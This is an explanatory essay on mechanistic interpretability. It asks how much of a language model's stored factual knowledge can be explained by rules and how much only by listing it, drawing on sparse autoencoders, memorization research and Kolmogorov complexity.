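# Memorized facts and unstructured residue as limits on interpreting what neural networks have learned

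## What language models store and how researchers try to explain it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the network to reduce a penalty for bad predictions, called the loss. In the process, the network learns grammar, some arithmetic, the capital of France and the teams of basketball players. Nobody enters this knowledge by hand, so there is no record of where it is stored. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover it by taking a trained network apart and describing in human terms what the parts compute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

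Source code often contains both short algorithms and long tables of data that the algorithms read from. Reverse engineering can recover a table, but it can't turn the table into an algorithm. Researchers don't know how much of a language model resembles such a table, and the answer limits how short an explanation of the model can be.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. Training sets a transformer's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed afterwards. For each input, the network multiplies and adds with these weights to compute new numbers called activations. The knowledge is stored in the weights, but researchers mostly observe its effects in the activations.

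A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list that may hold a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's output so far. A final matrix converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

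Attention layers move information between tokens. In a sentence about an athlete, an attention head can copy information from the name to the position where the model has to predict the team. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. They multiply the stream by a matrix, pass each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. According to past work, MLP layers play a crucial role in factual recall, but Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding them than attention layers.

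Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later layer to find the direct effect of the earlier on the later. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. The shortest path skips every layer and runs from a token's starting vector to the output scores. It can only encode which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues found that it often holds pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack", which makes it one of the clearest examples of a stored list in a transformer.

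### Rules, exceptions and arbitrary facts

Most English nouns form their plural by adding "s", a short rule that works even for nouns the speaker has never heard. "Child" is an exception, so a learner has to store "children" separately. Basketball players' teams follow no rule at all, so knowing where LeBron James plays doesn't help someone work out where Donovan Mitchell plays.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind defined terms for such cases in a series of posts on how language models recall facts. Pure memorization means learning input–output pairs where the examples already seen don't help predict new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is overall (the base rates). The obvious way to do this is with a lookup table, which pairs each input with its output and has no internal rule. A rule of thumb is a pattern that gives the right answer in many cases but leaves exceptions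 to memorize, as with plurals.

Recalling real facts is seldom pure memorization. The team chose athletes' sports as a test case because the task looked close to pure memorization, but even there the last token of a name alone allows better guesses than chance, since a name can hint at where someone comes from and therefore at their sport. The model they studied did far better than they expected such hints to allow, so it had to be relying mostly on recall. The team also argued that the only available explanation of pure memorization is the lookup table itself.

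### Features and superposition

To describe the rules a network has learned, researchers need to break the network into parts they can interpret. The neuron is the natural choice, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

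Much of the field therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers usually think of it as a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers that can be present more or less strongly. In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

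A space has only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a space with many dimensions has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition means storing more features than there are neurons or dimensions, at the cost of some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this can happen. They trained a tiny network to compress twenty artificial features into five numbers and then rebuild all twenty, using a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When every feature was always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As they made the features sparser, meaning more often zero, the network stored more than five, at first by placing pairs in opposite directions.

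A single pair of features shows why this causes few errors. Suppose "mentions a cat" points up and "is an invoice" points down along the same line. On a text about a cat, the cat feature comes through at full strength, while the invoice feature comes out negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors arise only on invoices that mention a cat. If each feature is active in one text in a hundred, independently of the other, that is one text in ten thousand.

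Even without superposition, a model that predicts tokens can reduce its loss by using one neuron for several contexts. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with one on-off neuron and four contexts that never occur together, each followed by its own token. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one context and about 0.7 if it fires for two.

Researchers disagree about how tangled large models are. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its canonical evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or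 fewer of the cases they sampled. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

Cleaner neurons would make a network easier to read, but would not by themselves make its facts follow rules. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap examined adds the token "John" when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels or asks for a program that cracks passwords (John the Ripper). The neuron's output is easy to read, but nothing about the word "John" explains why the two questions share an answer.

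### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are in superposition, someone has to separate them. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It begins with an activation x, a list of numbers recorded at one place in the model for one token. The encoder subtracts a constant offset b, multiplies by a matrix E with many more rows than x has entries, adds another offset c and applies a ReLU:

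z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

The entries of z are the latents, one for each entry in the dictionary, and on any given token nearly all of them should be zero. The decoder gives each latent its own direction, stored as a column of a matrix D. It scales each direction by the value of its latent, adds them up and puts the offset back:

SAE(x) = Dz + b

Training then adjusts E, D and the offsets to make the following quantity small across a huge sample of activations:

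‖x − SAE(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z)

The left-hand part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand part is the sparsity term, which penalizes active latents with weight λ. Without it, a dictionary this large could copy x exactly and reveal nothing. Designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use one type that keeps only the k largest latents and needs no penalty, and another that penalizes the number of active latents regardless of their size. Every design leaves some reconstruction error, x − SAE(x), which researchers also call dark matter.

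The procedure does not assign meanings to latents, so researchers infer them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each latent and testing what happens when they switch it off. Bricken and colleagues found one latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and switching the latent off worsened the model's predictions of Arabic characters. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responded to a mix of non-English languages.

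### Measuring what the dictionary misses

Researchers mostly use two scores. The first, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction misses. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it as the variance of the error, summed over all dimensions, divided by the same sum for the original activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that always returns the average activation scores 1.

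A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can mislead, because directions with large variance dominate it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an extreme case in which autoencoders trained on the model Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, which is easy to reconstruct. In the remaining directions, which carry the content according to the paper, the autoencoders leave 33.0% of the variance unexplained.

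Loss recovered measures behaviour instead. The researcher runs the model three times: intact, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the true activations, and with those activations set to zero. Then

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − loss intact)

In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and one of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They advised taking these numbers with "a significant grain of salt", and they expected a long tail of features, so that each further percentage point would take more latents than the last. The percentages are also measured against deleting the layer's output, which can hurt the model's performance so much that even a crude substitute looks good by comparison.

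*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered alongside a relative error, which is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the activation. This number differs from FVU because it compares lengths rather than variances. For activations that average to zero, a constant relative error of 0.3 can correspond to an FVU of 0.09. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that papers have reported several such quantities under the name "dark matter" and that the values are not interchangeable.

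### Four kinds of residue

Suppose an autoencoder reached an FVU of zero and every latent had a clear label. Some labels would be like that of a latent Bricken and colleagues found, which predicts the "19" in "COVID-19". Others would name a single memorized sentence. The account would be complete, but part of it would still be a list. How much of what a network has learned could be explained only by listing it? Description length, the number of bits needed to state something exactly in a given language, makes this question more precise. Content is incompressible if it has no description appreciably shorter than itself.

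Residue is whatever an explanation leaves unaccounted for. Some of it may be incompressible. A thousand random pairings of names and numbers, for example, have no underlying principle, so a researcher who keeps searching for one is wasting time. It makes more sense to list the pairings, check them, and perhaps remove some. To find out why the model stores them, the Google DeepMind team suggests tracing them back to the training data.

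Structure too rare to have been found yet looks much like a lack of structure, but it would be a mistake to give up on explaining it. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on some strings of base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, and at first they could see no rule for when it fired. It turned out to prefer strings that decode to ordinary text. A dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for all base64, and the distinction appeared only in a dictionary of 4,096. The remedy for this kind of residue is a bigger dictionary, more data, or a closer look.

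The method itself also introduces error. An autoencoder assumes that activations are sums of a few directions. If part of an activation is dense, or if the encoder picks the wrong latents, some error will remain however regular the underlying computation is. Enlarging the dictionary may not help, in which case the researcher needs a different tool. Engels and colleagues try to distinguish the possible sources of error by splitting it into a part due to absent features, a part that a linear function of the activation can predict, and a part that it can't.

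Connections that serve no function complicate the interpretation of weights rather than activations. When features share limited space, multiplying out the matrices gives nonzero virtual weights between unrelated features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study these interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to an account of the whole model. Bricken and colleagues had earlier seen a likely instance when they trained two models that differed only in their random starting point. Both models developed an Arabic-script feature. Its strong effects on Arabic characters matched across the two models, but its many small effects on other tokens were largely uncorrelated. If those small effects arise only because features share space, they don't reflect anything the model has learned, and researchers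 should show that they serve no function and leave them out of the explanation.

The largest research programmes have moved away from seeking complete accounts of models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team previously aimed mainly to decompose models fully, but now puts more weight on work that can help AI safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Lindsey's reasons include the demands of current safety work, so the change is weak evidence about whether a full account is possible.

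Evidence on this comes from theory, controlled experiments and dissection of trained models. Theory can prove that some content has no short description, or set an upper limit on how much a given number of weights can hold, but it can't show how much of a particular trained model's content has no short description. In controlled experiments, researchers make the data themselves. If they assign labels at random, no rule exists, so the network must have memorized whatever it gets right beyond the base rate. Researchers can also construct the storage directly. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) does this with MLPs that hold chosen facts without any retraining. This shows one way a network could store facts, but not whether ordinary training arrives at the same one. Dissection, which Dugan and colleagues call the forensic approach, examines models that ordinary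 training produced, but nobody knows the right answer in advance. When researchers search such a model and find no rule, the rule may be absent or the search may have been too weak.

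## Why pure memorization may have no explanation shorter than a list

In December 2023, Rajamanoharan, Nanda, Kramár and Shah of Google DeepMind argued that pure memorization involves no general rule, so a stronger search would not find one. They made this argument after failing to work out how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. The argument is about the task rather than the model, so it should hold for any network that performs a pure memorization task.

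### The argument from features

Two sets of red and blue points are drawn on a sheet of paper. In the first set, both the positions and the colours are random. In the second, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, and all the points in a cluster share a colour. A learner has to give the colour of each point.

A microfeature, such as "is point number 412", describes an input so specifically that it gives little information about other inputs. A macrofeature, such as "lies in the top-left cluster", is general enough to hold for many inputs. Both sets have microfeatures, since anyone can number the points. But only the checkerboard has macrofeatures that help with the task, because a learner can identify which cluster a new point belongs to and answer with that cluster's colour.

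No macrofeature can help with the random set. Other points could share such a feature, so it would also help a learner guess the colours of new points, which the definition of pure memorization rules out. The answer itself may seem like a counterexample, since "plays basketball" is true of many athletes and predicts their sport perfectly. The Google DeepMind team excludes it because the network has that feature only after it has finished the lookup.

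Any value that the network computes between the name and the sport must therefore represent either an irrelevant macrofeature or a mixture of microfeatures with no simpler description. The team found irrelevant macrofeatures in Pythia. For instance, the residual stream carries "first name is George" past every layer to the output, but this feature reveals little about how the model finds the sport.

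Interpretability researchers usually hope to find a circuit, a graph of simple operations whose inputs and outputs all mean something in terms of the problem. If the network's intermediate values have no such meaning, the only circuit left is the limiting case, a lookup table that lists the answer for every athlete.

The argument allows for an interpretable first stage, in which the network assembles a name from its tokens. "First name is George" is irrelevant on its own, but together with "surname is Brett" it identifies one man, and a circuit could describe how the network combines the two. The argument applies to the next step, from the identified person to his sport.

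### Neurons as lookup tables

The values inside a memorizing network do have one exact interpretation, which is available for every network. Take a finite set of inputs and write down a neuron's output on each. The team imagines a neuron that outputs 3 on LeBron James, 1 on Aaron Judge, and so on:

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

Each "is" term equals 1 for the named athlete and 0 for everyone else. Only one of these terms is nonzero on any input, so the sum reproduces the neuron's output exactly, and the neuron is a lookup table. A weighted sum of lookup tables is also a lookup table, so each layer's output and the network as a whole are lookup tables too. Training amounts to finding tables whose sum is high for the right answer and low for the wrong ones.

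Invented numbers for two neurons and four athletes show what this looks like:

| Athlete | Sport | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | basketball | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Donovan Mitchell | basketball | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Aaron Judge | baseball | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| George Brett | baseball | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Neuron A can't separate the sports with a single cut-off, because its highest and lowest values both belong to baseball players. Neuron B can't either, because it gives James, a basketball player, and Judge, a baseball player, the same value. But the difference between the two neurons' values is positive for both basketball players and negative for both baseball players. The only explanation for neuron A's output of 4 for Brett is that it helps give this difference the right sign.

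Networks that generalize are also lookup tables in this sense. On the 70,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, every neuron is a table with 70,000 entries. But if the high entries of a neuron in an image classifier all belong to pictures with a vertical edge on the left, the short description "detects a vertical edge on the left" can replace the table. It also predicts what the neuron will do on pictures outside the table. Such a description is possible because images have edges and edges help to classify them.

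An exact explanation of a network is easy to get. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one, the complete trace of the network's computation on an input. The trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input, but it is seldom concise or illuminating. The weights are also an exact description, but a very long one. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) calculates that a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per parameter, while a person reading without sleep could read about 4 billion bits of English in a year. At that rate, reading the weights would take 14 years.

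The belief that networks have simpler explanations is an assumption, which *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls "explanatory optimism" and treats as a conjecture. The paper proposes that if a model's parts have no simpler interpretation, a failure to find a shorter description will show this. But a failed search is weak evidence, since a better search might succeed. The argument about pure memorization doesn't depend on a search, because it starts from how the answers relate to the inputs.

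### Whether the lookup could be organized

A network's lookup could be organized in an explainable way even if its contents have no explanation. A telephone directory, for example, is a list, but one sentence about alphabetical order explains how to find any entry. The Google DeepMind team considers one such hypothesis, based on bagging, a technique that combines many weak predictors. Each neuron would predict the athlete's sport poorly, but the neurons' errors would be largely independent, so the sum of their outputs would be accurate.

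The team has two worries about this approach. Nobody knows how to search efficiently through hypotheses about organization, and refuting one leaves many similar hypotheses that are often harder to refute. It is also unclear what use a confirmed hypothesis would be if the intermediate values still had no meaning. These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but they don't show that no organization exists. The argument rules out a meaningful reading of the values that carry the answer, but there could still be a short account of the mechanism that works for thousands of facts at once, with the facts themselves as the data.

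The conclusion also doesn't quite follow from the definition. By definition, old examples don't help with new ones, but a network can still use accidental patterns among the old ones to store them. If coin flips decide the colours of 1,000 points, some region will be mostly red by luck. People use such accidents when they remember a door code because it happens to be a friend's birthday. With random labels the savings are nearly always tiny, because describing where the lucky regions are takes about as many bits as it saves. Real facts may contain more coincidences, and a network that used them would have some readable intermediate steps. The explanation would still be long, since each coincidence would account for only one or a few facts.

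### Memorization with rules of thumb

The Google DeepMind team's first example of a rule of thumb is the English plural. If a learner has to know the plurals of 10,000 nouns, 200 of them irregular, the rule "add s" and a list of 200 exceptions can replace a list of 10,000 entries. It makes sense to look inside a network for a macrofeature that corresponds to the rule, but not to expect one that explains the irregular plural "children".

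In the team's second example, each point has a colour and a shape. Neither follows from the point's position, but blue points are nearly always circles and red points are nearly always crosses. Suppose there are 1,000 points and 50 break the pattern. Storing both facts separately takes 2,000 bits, one bit for each colour and one for each shape. The learner can instead store the 1,000 colours, the rule, and a list of the 50 exceptions. This takes a little over 1,500 bits, since naming one point out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. Similarly, a learner who has stored that an athlete plays for the Lakers doesn't need to store separately that the sport is basketball. In both cases, the rule reduces the storage needed for the second fact but not for the first.

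Exceptions are different from noise. If each point in a cluster had a 90% chance of being blue, the ideal learner would answer "90% blue" and ignore the occasional red point. In memorization with rules of thumb, the red point really is red and the learner has to get it right, just as someone learning English has to learn that the plural of "child" is "children".

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, use a standard formula for this division of labour. They write the total description length of some data D under a model M as

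L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to state whatever the model leaves over. For plurals, M is "add s" and the leftovers are the irregular nouns. A model compresses the data if this sum is smaller than the cost of listing everything. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes memorization as the limit at which there is no genuine compression. The description then grows with the number of examples rather than with the complexity of any regularity behind them. Freeborn expects most real systems to fall somewhere in between, and notes that lookup can still be a reliable way to predict within a narrow domain.

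To apply the formula to a network, we must choose what to describe. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that researchers use current methods to look for short descriptions of a network's activations, or of the weights that matter on a given input, but ultimately want short descriptions of its computation. The paper adds that nobody yet has a principled, general measure of how simple a part of the computation is. A method could therefore identify the few weights involved in recalling a fact without showing whether those weights implement a rule or a table.

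### Explaining a fact by its source

Even if nobody can explain how a network gets from "LeBron James" to "Lakers", there may be a good explanation of why it gives that answer. It may have read it somewhere. The Google DeepMind team suggests using influence functions, which estimate how a model's prediction would change if someone removed a training example and trained the model again. Retraining once per example would be far too expensive, so the method approximates the effect of a training example z on a query q with

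∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, and each gradient ∇L shows how small changes to the weights would affect the loss on that text. H is a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. If the two gradients point the same way after correcting for this curvature, training on z probably made the model better at q. For a large language model, H is too big to invert, so researchers have to approximate its inverse as well.

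Attempts to trace facts to their sources in the training data have had mixed results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences that contained a given fact or grammatical pattern and trained a second model on the rest to check that it no longer learned the property. They tested whether influence functions pointed to the missing sentences. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property. They also cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact made the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Another study they cite found that models recalled some facts with no matching co-occurrence in the training data, and attributed this to common answers and transfer from related facts. Such facts have no single source, and recalling them isn't pure memorization.

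Some of the failures come from the attribution method. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that one standard method found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Only a few tokens in a document carry the evidence, and averaging over the whole text dilutes it. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would, even if it states the fact. Removing this factor and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share found by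 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

*DATE-LM* (2025) also supports attribution. In its tests, attribution methods beat plain text search when shared wording no longer revealed the answer, and retraining the model without the examples they identified changed its factual answers.

Tracing a memorized fact to its source can explain why a model states it, and may help researchers find where an error came from, but it doesn't make the explanation shorter. Explaining a thousand unrelated facts this way takes a thousand sources, each usually longer than the fact it explains.

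### The training recipe and the trained network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) reached a similar conclusion earlier, by a different route, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code, which students understand, can define a network that learns to recognize objects. After training, the network has millions of weights, and they know nobody who feels they understand how it works.

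Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference between tic-tac-toe and Go by compressibility. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no known short set of rules for judging a position. Its rules have a heavy tail, meaning that any small set of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable games at perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰. An insight that rules out half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, and it would take more than 5,000 insights, each halving the games that remain, to get down to a single game.

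Networks with human-like abilities should be even harder to compress, because much of what they need to know consists of peculiarities of the world. Balloons, in the paper's example, are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. No principle implies these facts, and people know similar things about perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. Most of the information in a working network therefore comes from its training data, which the paper describes as arguably incompressible. People can still communicate the architecture, loss function, learning rule and optimization method used to produce the network, along with a pointer to the data. The paper recommends that neuroscientists likewise study how the brain learns.

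However, Go and the balloon facts resist compression for different reasons. A short program could play Go perfectly by searching every continuation, though it would take far too long to run. The rules determine which moves are good, but a way to find them quickly seems to need a long description. A short program could not deduce the colour of the balloons in the song, however long it ran. A researcher who studies a Go network can reasonably hope to find better concepts, but the balloon facts would still have to be listed.

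Programs have learned Go from its rules alone by playing against themselves, so the recipe for training a Go network can be both short and complete. The recipe for a language model is complete only if it includes the training text, which is usually much longer than the model's weights. Describing the model by its recipe separates the part that people can understand from the part they can't, but the full description is usually longer than the weights.

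A more recent paper, *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), makes the stronger claim stated in its title. The claim seems too strong, since forming regular plurals is useful and has a short explanation. The paper still describes interpretability that builds local causal understanding as valuable.

### The analogy with temperature

Some neuroscientists hope to describe the brain at a middle level, much as temperature and pressure predict much of what a gas will do without anyone tracking every molecule. Lillicrap and Kording think the analogy is misleading, because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that a rough model could help predict eye movements. But a model that could perform the brain's harder tasks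 would need to contain the information about the world that those tasks depend on, so it would no longer be compact.

The Google DeepMind team uses the same physics, comparing a macrofeature to the temperature of a gas and a microfeature to the position and velocity of each molecule. Memorization tasks are like questions that require the molecular detail. On this view, the analogy fails for stored facts but may hold for grammar, arithmetic and whatever else in a network generalizes. Lillicrap and Kording's argument is weaker for what generalizes, because it relies on the world being incompressible, and parts of the world can be compressed.

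### Whether understanding has to be compact

Lillicrap and Kording write that compactness is necessary for meaningful understanding "at least so far", and they allow that people or future AI systems may one day understand trained networks. In a short, informal reply, *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) object that a person can understand a network's code without understanding the network, just as a person can know physics without understanding the brain. A programmer can explain how a mistake in the code affects the rest of the program, but often nobody can explain why a bad choice of architecture hurts performance. The criticism of the recipe as an explanation is fair, since the training code is the same whether the model learns that James plays for the Lakers or for another team.

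Ierusalem and Senin also doubt that code is clear because it is compact. They argue that if a model had 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code, people would still understand the code better. They are probably right, but code has structure at every level, unlike a table of arbitrary pairs. A model can also be hard to understand as a whole even when each part is readable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) suggests that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, if transparency means that a person can contemplate the entire model at once.

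Philosophers disagree about how closely understanding is tied to compression. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, holds that to understand something is to have a small representation from which one can generate much useful information about it. He contrasts a student who memorized an entire logical proof for an exam, and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step, with a logician who remembers a few main ideas and rebuilds the rest. He treats understanding as a matter of degree, which lets him answer the objection that his six-year-old daughter understands why he is late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, although she has compressed nothing. He replies that she has some understanding, but that an adult who knows about meetings can generate more from the same fact and so understands better. A purely memorized pair leaves almost nothing more to generate. Wilkenfeld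 also accepts that people must store some data explicitly, so a list inside an explanation doesn't prevent understanding of the rest.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish understanding from compression. Kepler reduced the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets to three laws. Rewriting the records in shorthand would also have shortened them, but it would have taught nobody anything about planets. Likewise, a compressed file of a network's weights is shorter than the original but explains nothing. The shortest description can even be harder to use. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single operator, ↑ ("not both"), but "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B).

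Queloz and Beckmann also argue that people value short principles partly for social reasons, because they need to show what they understand and teach it to others. Training for accuracy alone doesn't put this pressure on a network. They therefore expect "opaque understanding", in which a system captures real structure in a form too complicated to communicate. Opaque structure and a memorized list can look alike, because a researcher can't find a short explanation for either. But a system that has captured real structure should also do well on new cases. With the randomly coloured points, no learner can predict a new point's colour better than the base rate, and once each colour is stored as a single bit, shorthand can't shorten the record either.

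## Information theory: telling structure from randomness in stored knowledge

Kolmogorov complexity makes precise the claim that no shorthand can shorten a record of random colours. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Any data inside the program count towards its length. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The first million digits of π also have low complexity, although they look random. If a string has no pattern, the shortest program is "print" followed by the string, so its complexity is about equal to its length.

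The choice of programming language makes little difference to the complexity of a long string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain that a compiler written in LISP lets a LISP machine run any Java program, so a string's LISP complexity exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the compiler. The same holds in reverse. This fixed difference hardly matters for a list of a million facts, but it can be much larger than the complexity of a single fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, so asking for the complexity of one fact makes little sense.

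Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 1,024 of these strings has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. In general, fewer than one in 2ᶜ strings of a given length can be shortened by more than c bits.

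### Splitting a description into a model and its leftovers

Most interesting data mix structure and randomness. The formula L(M) + L(D | M) from the discussion of irregular plurals splits a description into a model and whatever the model doesn't capture. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the shortest two-part description of a string is as short as its shortest description of any kind, to within a fixed constant. In their example, the string records observations of the planets. The model consists of the laws of gravity and the settings for these planets, and the remainder is measurement error.

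The total length doesn't settle where the model should end, though. A "model" that simply copies the whole string leaves nothing over, and its total can be just as short. Kolmogorov's structure function deals with this by limiting the size of the model. Here a model is a set S of strings that includes x, and picking x out of the set takes log₂|S| bits. For a limit of s bits on the model, the function gives the smallest possible leftover:

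h(s) = the minimum of log₂|S| over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ s

Suppose x has 1,000 bits, with a 0 in every odd position and coin flips in the even ones. A model of almost no bits can specify only the length of x, which leaves 1,000 bits to describe. Adding the rule that every odd position is 0 takes a few more bits and reduces the remainder to 500. After that, each bit added to the model removes at most one bit from the remainder, because only coin flips are left to record. The model that contains just the length and the rule is the minimal sufficient statistic, the smallest model that captures all the regularity in x.

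Grünwald and Vitányi use "noise" for the part of a string left over once its structure has been described. The word fits measurement errors but not exceptions that a learner has to get right, such as irregular plurals. The structure function shows how much of a string has to be listed, regardless of whether a learner needs that information.

### How many bits 1,500 athletes take

Suppose 1,500 athletes, as many as in the Google DeepMind test, each play one of three sports. Each sport is equally likely, and each athlete's sport is independent of the others. Naming one of three options takes log₂(3) ≈ 1.585 bits, so the whole list takes 1,500 × log₂(3) ≈ 2,377 bits. By the counting argument, fewer than one in a thousand possible lists can be shortened by more than about 10 bits. The 2,377 bits cover only the sports and assume the names are already known, in an agreed order.

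Now suppose names do carry a hint. A rule of thumb assigns a sport to each of 200 name endings, which takes 200 × 1.585 ≈ 317 bits. The description then has to mark the athletes that the rule gets wrong and say which of the other two sports each of them plays, at one bit per athlete. With invented accuracies, the totals in bits are:

| | Rule | Marking the errors | Correcting them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
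| No rule | 0 | – | 2,377 | 2,377 |
| Rule right for 60% | 317 | 1,456 | 600 | 2,373 |
| Rule right for 80% | 317 | 1,083 | 300 | 1,700 |

Guessing would be right for a third of athletes. A rule that is right for 60% still shortens the description by only four bits, because stating the rule and marking its 600 errors takes almost as many bits as listing every answer without it. A rule that is right for 80% saves 677 bits, but more than four-fifths of the remaining description is a list of exceptions.

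The same arithmetic gives the memory needed by a learner that is allowed some mistakes. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, use a standard formula for facts with r equally likely answers. If a learner may get a share D of them wrong, it needs at least

log₂(r) − h₂(D) − D·log₂(r − 1)

bits per fact, where h₂(D) = −D·log₂(D) − (1 − D)·log₂(1 − D). With three sports and 20% errors, this comes to 0.663 bits per athlete, or about 995 bits in total. If the sports really were random, any rule that got 80% of them right would therefore have to be about 995 bits long, which is exactly what it would save on the list. A rule of 317 bits can only do so well if names and sports are related.

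### Why nobody can certify that no explanation exists

Finding a 1,700-bit description proves that the complexity is at most about 1,700 bits, but it does not prove that nothing shorter exists. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the standard procedure for estimating complexity, which runs all programs in parallel and records the length of the shortest one so far that has printed x. This upper bound can only fall, and it eventually reaches the true value, but a researcher running the procedure cannot tell when it has.

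No program can compute K(x) for every x. Bédard (2025) proves this in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* with a version of Berry's paradox about "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", a phrase that describes the number in 19 syllables. Suppose a program could compute K. Another program could use it to go through all strings in order, find the first with complexity above some bound B, and print it. This second program contains the first one, the number B and a few instructions. Its length barely grows with B, so for a large enough B it is shorter than B bits. It would then print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

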